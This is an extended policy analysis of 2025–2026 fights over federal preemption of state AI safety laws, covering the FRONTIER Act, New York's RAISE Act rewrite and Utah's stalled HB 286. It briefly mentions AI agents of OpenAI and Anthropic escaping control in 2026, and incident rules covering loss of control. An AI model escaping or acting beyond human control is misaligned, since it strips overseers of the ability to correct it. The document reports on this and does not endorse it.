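The executive order required the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over AI laws that the administration considers unlawful. The order creates no new grounds for these suits, so they must rest on the Constitution or an existing statute, and a judge decides them. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado the following April, and no court has ruled on the department's argument.

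The order also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered "onerous". The list was to include laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so AI transparency laws were directly in scope. Listing doesn't invalidate a law, but the state may face a lawsuit and could lose part of its share of a $42 billion broadband program. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. Congress may attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear in advance and related to the program. Agencies may add only the conditions that Congress has allowed, so a state that lost money would have a good argument in court.

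The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was also to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when state laws requiring changes to a model's truthful output conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Agency rules can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has granted. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the commission had given up its authority to impose such rules. The FCC's authority over AI developers is at least as doubtful.

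The order does not itself preempt state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, and courts extend that priority to regulations that a statute authorizes. The order is an instruction to agencies, which falls into none of these categories. If such an instruction could preempt state law, a president could impose alone the preemption that the Senate had rejected 99–1 five months earlier.

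The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to preemption by the FCC.

The administration knew it needed a statute, and the order directed White House advisers to recommend one that would leave child safety laws alone. In a later framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

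### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. After months of looking for a Democratic partner, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts to join him by offering federal rules in exchange for preemption. Sponsors of the federal privacy bills had attempted the same trade. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped convince her, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a lawyer at LawAI.

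The two released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft. Its duties on frontier developers closely follow California's SB 53, and Bullock notes that the drafters copied some passages almost word for word. They added audits of large developers every six months by federally licensed organizations and fines of up to $1 million a day.

In return, states would be barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce laws that apply to everyone and laws on the use of AI after its release. Trahan's office said that California's training-data law, AB 2013, would be preempted and that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish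 between preempted and federalized laws.

How many other laws the clause would override depends on how courts read "specifically regulating". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects the clause to affect frontier laws most but finds the boundary unclear, because many state laws cover both development and use. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a law does in practice. In a 2012 case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Bullock concludes that, by the same reasoning, the clause would almost certainly override Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, and might override chatbot laws that a company can obey only by retraining its model.

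Bullock's reading seems safer for state legislators to plan around, because the draft defines development to include setting training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. Those activities cover most of what a state might want a developer to change.

More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress on June 16 to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Industry and labor groups also had objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

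### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The sponsors responded by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It keeps the draft's rules on frontier models and leaves out most of the rest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a version in which duties rise with a company's size. Any company that trains a frontier model would publish a report on each release. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and those above $10 billion would need continuous outside assessment. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days.

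The new preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The word "new" suggests that existing duties might survive, but the summary lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. On either reading, states could not strengthen those laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal rules.

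The change won over some critics of the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

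In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill of their own. Reuters reported its terms on September 11, citing unnamed sources, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes them. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not decided who would run the safety tests. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks could judge how many state laws were at risk.

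Anthropic also drafted a bill, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). A federal judge would have to approve the block, and the bill would preempt some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026). Disclosure and incident reporting are the main subjects of SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier.

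Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it could make stopping a dangerous release even harder. Anthropic replied that the bill reflected proposals it had made publicly since June. It also said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

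On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government limited emergency powers. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling," so states could still go further (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The same day, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

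| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific regulation, for ten years and later five | None | Removed, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
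| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | The same subjects, plus emergency orders | Sent to committee in July; sponsors revising it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unclear | Duty of care, power to block releases | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some disclosure and incident-reporting laws | Registered evaluators, blocks ordered by a judge | Company revising it |
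| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | None that are stronger | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Outline only |

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed parties, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The new Congress meets on January 3, and any bill still pending then will die and have to be reintroduced.

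Rijo concludes that the result closes the Republican path to preemption for at least two years. That is right about a moratorium that offers Democrats nothing in return, since a Democratic committee chair has no reason to schedule it. It is less certain for a deal that gives them something in exchange, because Democrats will still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to push Congress toward lighter rules.

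Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts the opposite: a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first few months of 2027. He thinks the defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump and Trump more willing to sign. He made this forecast the morning after the election, and it depends heavily on Trump, who is unpredictable. Both forecasts leave room for a federal law that preempts state rules on frontier models. The few state laws on frontier models are therefore the most exposed, and those on chatbots, hiring and personal data are the least exposed.

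### One rule or many

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling the same model in 50 states shouldn't have to obey 50 laws. The differences between state laws currently cost frontier developers little, because the transparency duties in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, and where they differ, a company can follow the strictest. For example, a company that reports every incident within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow also meets California's 15-day limit. Rules on high-risk AI differ much more, and they apply to ordinary employers and lenders. But the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers, so it would do little about the differences that cost small businesses the most.

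The argument for preemption is stronger for laws that states have not passed yet. If several states gained the power to shut down a model, as a state agency has recommended for California, a company could receive contradictory orders about a model that people use everywhere. Opponents of preemption also care most about future laws. Bullock's main objection to the June draft is that it would block any laws states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks will probably be greater.

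Some defenders of preemption add that one state should not write rules for the whole country, since the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Congress can use that power to preempt state laws, but when it hasn't, states have considerable freedom. A state law isn't unconstitutional merely because companies elsewhere must adapt to it. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from cramped pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states.

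National security is the strongest argument for federal rules. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock says the episode proves that Washington needs a proper legal process, with trained staff and a right of appeal. He also argues that no state agency can match the Commerce Department's capacity to write and enforce technical rules. Illinois requires audits but leaves the auditors' standards vague, and developers pay the auditors, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient.

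All of this supports a federal law, but it doesn't show that the law must override state laws. Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but he still thinks it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. Federal and state laws can operate together, though this would mean some duplicate reports. Preemption may be worth accepting if no federal law can pass without it. Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, had roughly this in mind when he called for a bill that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

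Advocates of state action point out that there is no comprehensive federal law. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Sponsors of the 2026 bills can answer that their bills would supply the missing law. But a federal law written for 2026 conditions might be hard to update, and states could not fill the gaps in the meantime. The three-year limit in the June draft was meant to ease that worry, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act's clause mentions no such limit.

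States also try policies before Congress does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as laboratories testing different approaches to frontier AI. The federal bills support that description, since they borrow SB 53's disclosures and propose audits like those in Illinois. Both sides can cite Colorado's replacement of its 2024 law. Businesses spent two years preparing for rules that never applied, but a mistake in a state law is easier to correct than one in a federal law.

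Many harms from AI also fall under local matters that states have always handled, such as fraud, sexual images and child safety. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, warned in May that preemption could threaten Massachusetts' ban on sexual deepfakes. The draft released in June exempts laws on how people use AI, so that ban would probably be safe. The concern is more serious for chatbot laws, because stopping a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm may require a company to change how it trains the model.

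### How preemption can stop a state bill without a federal law

Expected preemption gives undecided legislators a reason to wait, since Congress may cancel a bill they spend a session on. Opponents of state bills often argue that AI is a federal matter, as OpenAI did about SB 1047, but there is little evidence that this argument decides outcomes. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, weeks after the release of a federal draft that would override it, and Newsom cited the lack of a federal framework as a reason to sign SB 53. States also kept passing privacy laws after a House committee approved a preemptive federal bill in 2022.

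Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but by Brennen's count they had enacted about 10% fewer by July 1. That drop could have many causes. Waiting is also hard to detect, because a committee chair who decides to leave a subject to Congress just doesn't schedule a hearing.

The threat of lawsuits or lost money has been clearly tested only in Colorado, where pressure to rewrite the law began long before the Justice Department intervened. The law's diversity exemption was also unusually easy for the department to challenge. A plain duty to publish a safety framework is harder to challenge, and California, Connecticut and Illinois all enacted AI transparency laws after the order.

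The evidence that the threat to withhold money deterred states is even weaker. Every state has a share of the broadband program, so those three states acted despite the risk of losing theirs. The threat may matter more in a poor rural state whose legislators are already lukewarm about a bill. Even if the condition on the grant is legally doubtful, the state would have to go without the money while it sued.

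The best evidence is for **direct political pressure**, in which the White House or its allies tell state legislators to drop a bill. The White House sent a memo against a Utah bill in 2026. Such a memo needs no legal basis, and a court cannot strike it down. David Stauss, a lawyer who follows state privacy and AI bills, told the IAPP that the administration had "played a role in killing bills in states like Utah and Florida" (Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Both states have Republican legislatures, whose members have reason to avoid a conflict with a Republican president.

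Even some Republicans resist this pressure. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* describes Republican lawmakers in red states condemning preemption and continuing with their own bills, and nearly half of the state legislators who signed the June letter were Republicans. The president has few allies in the Democratic states that have passed the most demanding laws. Stauss wonders whether the administration will have the same influence in 2027, after an election in which Democrats took governorships and several legislative chambers from Republicans.

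## New York's RAISE Act: passed, then rewritten before signature

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. She signed only after legislators had promised to replace almost the whole text with one based on California's SB 53. The bill they had passed six months earlier was much stricter than the replacement.

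### What the legislature passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both New York City Democrats, sponsored the bill, and two Republican senators co-sponsored it. Both chambers passed it on June 12, 2025.

The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), as passed by the legislature, applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Most frontier models would have met the definition by using more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million in computing. The bill also covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller one cost more than $5 million.

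Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and show state officials a nearly complete one on request. The protocol would have had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

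The bill went beyond disclosure by prohibiting a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, contained a similar ban.

Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. Events that hurt nobody could count, including the theft of a model's weights, the failure of an important safety control, or a model acting without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Individuals could not have sued under the act.

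### The audit that was already gone

Published accounts disagree about whether the bill required outside audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists them among the duties the legislature approved. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes a yearly audit in the law Hochul signed in December and treats its removal as part of her rewrite.

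The bill Gounardes introduced in March 2025 (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)) required a yearly independent audit with a published report, and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The version that passed contains neither provision. Legislators amended the bill on June 3 and June 9, according to Open States, and voted three days after the second set of changes. Cooley's account of the "original law" matches the March version, including a $5 million spending threshold that legislators also removed before the vote. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) correctly places the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

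The sponsors had already given up the audits to get the bill through, so Hochul did not remove them. The sponsors had also changed the penalties, which the March version set at 5% of a developer's training costs for a first violation and 15% after that. For a company that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million before the governor was involved.

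### Why the decision waited until December

A New York governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once the legislature delivers it (City & State, *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures*, 2025). In practice the legislature holds most bills until the governor's office asks for them, so the governor largely decides when the ten days begin. The RAISE Act was one of only five bills that Hochul had not yet requested by midday on December 9, according to *consider calling the ny governor about the raise act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The legislature delivered it that day, which gave her until December 20.

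The delay changed what Hochul could ask for. When New York's legislators voted in June, California's SB 53 did not yet contain its transparency requirements, and Newsom did not sign it until the end of September. By December, Hochul could point to it as an enacted law.

The governor could also change the bill without vetoing it. In a chapter amendment, the governor and the legislative leaders agree privately on changes, the governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature passes a second bill making those changes the following year. Nothing compels legislators to pass the second bill, but they have to negotiate the state budget with the same governor a few weeks later, and she has most of the power in those talks.

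Hochul often negotiates changes to bills before signing them. She vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025, or 27%, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). She vetoed 140 of these and signed the other 88, about one in ten of the bills passed, in return for changes. In 2022 she vetoed 165 bills and obtained amendments to another 115 (New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill Hochul Vetoed in 2022* (2023)). Many chapter amendments only fix details (City & State, 2021), but the RAISE amendment repealed the operative text and replaced it.

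A sponsor has little to bargain with at this stage. New York's legislators do not override vetoes, even of bills that passed unanimously, so a governor who threatens a veto can be sure it will stand. The sponsor's main alternative to accepting her terms is to start over in January.

### Advertising, money and letters

Both sides spent the six months lobbying Governor Hochul. NetChoice and another trade association, the Chamber of Progress, asked her to veto the bill. In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, NetChoice objected that the bill would punish developers for crimes other people committed with their tools, and that it would compel speech. The compelled-speech objection applies just as well to SB 53, which has many of the same publication duties.

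The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran ads about the act to win over voters. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, it spent almost $60,000 on Google ads from late June, and Google showed them more than 6 million times. It spent a similar amount on Facebook ads by early August, though some of that may have concerned other New York bills. Some ads supplied a form letter for readers to send to the governor. One of the network's contracts promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to speak up for "responsible AI". The view count includes repeat views by the same people, and about $120,000 is a small sum in a state of about 20 million. The ads may have been meant less to persuade the public than to show the governor that somebody would pay to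 make the bill unpopular.

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, Cornell and New York University, also bought ads against the bill late in the year. The Verge put the cost at between $17,000 and $25,000. The bill exempted academic research, so the universities had little to fear from it directly. Their membership in the alliance doesn't show that they approved the ads.

In early December, Leading the Future began attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. It is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, and is funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In its ad, the committee accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, compares the committee to Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry used to pay for ads against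 unfriendly candidates. Josh Vlasto, who leads Leading the Future, used to work for Fairshake. New York's primary was still more than six months away, so the ad may also have been a warning to Hochul, who faced election in 2026.

The bill's supporters also raised money. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, about twice what the American Innovators Network had spent on those ads. Hochul's spokesperson said donations have no effect on government decisions. On December 12, more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media, sent Hochul a letter urging her to sign the bill as passed (Tech Oversight Project (2025)). The letter made the bill easier to defend in public, but the bill dealt with weapons and runaway models and had no rules on children's chatbots. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton also supported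 it, as did 84% of New Yorkers in polling cited by Transformer.

### The governor's replacement

Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's, with minimal changes, according to two people who had seen the proposal and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of them summed up the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it." MultiState reports that the alternative was a veto.

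Legislative leaders won back some provisions during the ten days. The final text is in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
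| Distilled models | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Usual time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What must be reported | Events that show a higher risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have caused harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
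| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | None |

The sponsors stressed the return of the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. An imminent danger to life requires an alert within 24 hours, as in California. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them to describe only their approach.

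But the faster deadline applies to far fewer events, because the amended law uses California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Under the June text, OpenAI and Anthropic would arguably have had to tell New York within three days about escapes like those of their AI agents in 2026, but under the amended law they might not have to report them at all.

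The change from training costs to revenue excludes companies that build powerful models before they sell much. Transformer cites Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as an example. Such companies still have to report critical incidents and publish a basic report when they release a frontier model, but the penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so the act provides no fine if a smaller company ignores these duties.

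The complaint that dropping the distillation rule "let China off the hook" seems overstated. A person who spoke to Lapowsky made it because the rule had been written with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. The June bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, counting only the cost of final training runs, so a company that distilled a model cheaply could have stayed below the threshold. Even if DeepSeek had exceeded it, New York would have had trouble collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

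### What the rewrite added

California's text also added duties that the June bill lacked, including a transparency report on each new frontier model and regular confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The threshold for a catastrophe is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the June bill.

Other additions have no counterpart in SB 53. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies the company, its contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

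Those fees pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office receives the incident reports, which the public cannot see, and will publish yearly totals from 2028. It may also write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements. California gave its emergency services office no comparable power over developers. New York's Department of Financial Services already collects reports of cyberattacks from financial companies.

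The state lost some access to information in exchange. The June bill entitled officials to see a developer's safety protocol with almost nothing blacked out. The amended law requires companies to keep the unredacted version for five years but does not say that officials may read it. The new penalty clause also omits the power to seek an injunction, although the attorney general has a general power to seek one against companies that repeatedly break the law.

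Gounardes introduced the amendment on January 8, 2026. The Senate passed it on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*). The amendment postponed the act's effective date to January 1, 2027, but the original act was to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it. New York therefore apparently had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models for about a week, though nobody intended to enforce it.

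### Did lobbying gut the bill?

The sponsors call the result a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the state had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step". Both had an incentive to say so, particularly Bores, who was running for Congress partly on the act. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between vetoing the act and signing the governor's first proposal, since California already required companies to do everything in that proposal.

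Some evidence suggests that industry pressure moved Hochul. She proposed the deletion in the same week as the super PAC's ad, and one person who had read her proposal told Lapowsky that "the super PAC scared her". That person was guessing at her motives, though, and the ad attacked somebody else. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto and did not get one. Tech:NYC, which lobbies for the city's own technology companies, preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources, but Hochul ignored those preferences in her proposal. If she had been working through the industry's requests, she would probably have kept that language. She also rewrites about a tenth of the bills that reach her, so her intervention alone is not a sign of unusual pressure.

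Hochul gave a different reason in her approval message, writing that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This is a reasonable criticism of the ban on releases, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and a company could have learned only in court, after a release, that it had misjudged one. It is a weaker criticism of the incident reports, which the June text described in some detail.

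Matching California lets the companies that the act binds prepare one safety framework and one report per model for both states. Having nearly the same law in two large states also makes it harder to complain about a patchwork of state laws, as Congress and the White House were doing to argue for preemption. But uniformity did not require most of the cuts. A company can follow a stricter rule in New York and a looser one in California, as it will with the 72-hour deadline. Neither the ban on dangerous releases nor higher fines would have conflicted with SB 53.

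The two explanations also overlap, because lobbying shaped SB 53 itself. Its $500 million threshold, $1 million penalty cap and injury requirement all come from amendments that Wiener accepted to satisfy opponents. Even if Hochul wanted only consistency, adopting California's wording meant adopting those concessions, so the industry did not have to win them again in Albany.

It is fair to say that the rewrite gutted incident reporting and the ban on releases, but the final act requires companies to publish more than the June bill did and has an office to check that they do. If the bill had been vetoed and the sponsors had started over in January 2026, they might have ended up with a stronger law. In California, most of the vetoed bills described earlier came back a year later in a form that Newsom signed, and by the summer of 2026 public alarm and the companies' own statements had made stricter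 rules much easier to pass. In December 2025, however, the sponsors could not have known that this would happen, and a federal ban on state AI laws seemed a real possibility.

### Attempts to restore what was lost

Gounardes began trying to restore provisions less than two months after Hochul signed the amendment. In May 2026 he introduced a bill, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), that would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier if neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state office. Payment could not depend on the result. These rules address a familiar weakness of audits, that the company being checked picks and pays the checker. A second bill would have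 the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. LegiList's *S 10456* shows no action on that bill after it went to committee on the day he introduced it.

Hochul's position has also moved. In September 2026, while announcing the new office's first full-time employee, she said the state could require safeguards such as a kill switch (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But the act lets the office write rules only to carry out the existing duties and to add reports or publications. A kill switch requirement would do neither, so Hochul would probably have to ask the legislature for a power over models much like the one she had it remove. Meanwhile, the office opened registration for developers in November, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New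 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

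## Utah and Florida: bills stopped in Republican legislatures

New York's RAISE Act lost much of its text but was signed, while AI bills in Utah and Florida stalled in legislatures that Republicans control. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have put duties much like California's on frontier developers, but it never got a vote of the full House. In Florida, the House ignored an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis had championed and the state Senate had passed twice. White House officials had contacted lawmakers in both states about the legislation, but the leaders who blocked the bills also had their own reasons.

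### What HB 286 would have required

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the version a House committee approved, uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a public safety plan on catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model.

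Unlike SB 53, Utah's bill would have required a second plan, on child protection, from any large developer running a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan had to explain how the company assessed and reduced the risk of its chatbot driving a child to self-harm or severe emotional distress.

The bill's definition of an incident was also broader than California's. A developer would have had 15 days to report the theft of a model's weights to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, even if the theft hurt nobody. It would also have had to report a loss of control that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Employees who faced retaliation for reporting a danger could have sued for double back pay, according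 to the bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group.

Cost was not much of an obstacle. Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimates about $105,000 a year plus $54,800 once.

### Six weeks in the Utah House

Fiefia introduced the bill on January 20, 2026. A week later the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved it 8–0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Fiefia told the committee he was not trying to micromanage algorithms. He wanted companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe" (Utah News Dispatch, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

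The bill reached the House floor on February 5, and the House circled it. In Utah, circling a bill sets it aside without a vote until members agree to bring it back. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, made the motion, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. Circling often doesn't stop a bill. On March 4 the Senate circled HB 276, a bill on digital content, then passed it the same day, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

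HB 286 stayed circled for almost four weeks. The House returned it to the Rules Committee on March 3, and the session ended at midnight on March 6. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill's last action as its filing that day with the House bills that did not pass. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* carries a correction because an earlier version reported that HB 286 had passed. The bill never reached the Senate, where a different bill by Fiefia died.

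The White House sent its memo on February 12, a week after the motion that set the bill aside. UPR dates the memo a few days before the motion, but the legislative history on the Better Utah Institute's tracker rules that out. The memo therefore can't explain why the bill left the floor, though earlier phone calls might. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news of the memo, reported that White House officials had urged Fiefia over the previous two weeks not to move the bill forward. Those calls could have begun shortly before or shortly after the motion on February 5.

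### One sentence from Washington

In a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles the president's relations with states, said it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The office cited no law and asked for no amendment. A source told Axios that an official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would make him happy. Axios reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House.

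House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters that he could understand some of the administration's concerns, because a state should not write national security rules for the federal government, and that his chamber would keep studying the bill. He later told the Deseret News that it "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time. Cullimore told the same newspaper that HB 286 departed from Utah's usual approach of regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Governor Spencer Cox said in PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) that he broadly agreed with the federal government, and that "some bills even here" had tried to stifle innovation.

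These men all spoke after the memo, so their words can't show what they would have done without it. Cullimore's objection is the easiest to accept as sincere, since he had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws and they follow the approach he described. It is less convincing as a reading of HB 286, which would have made companies describe their precautions and report failures without setting any standard for how they trained a model.

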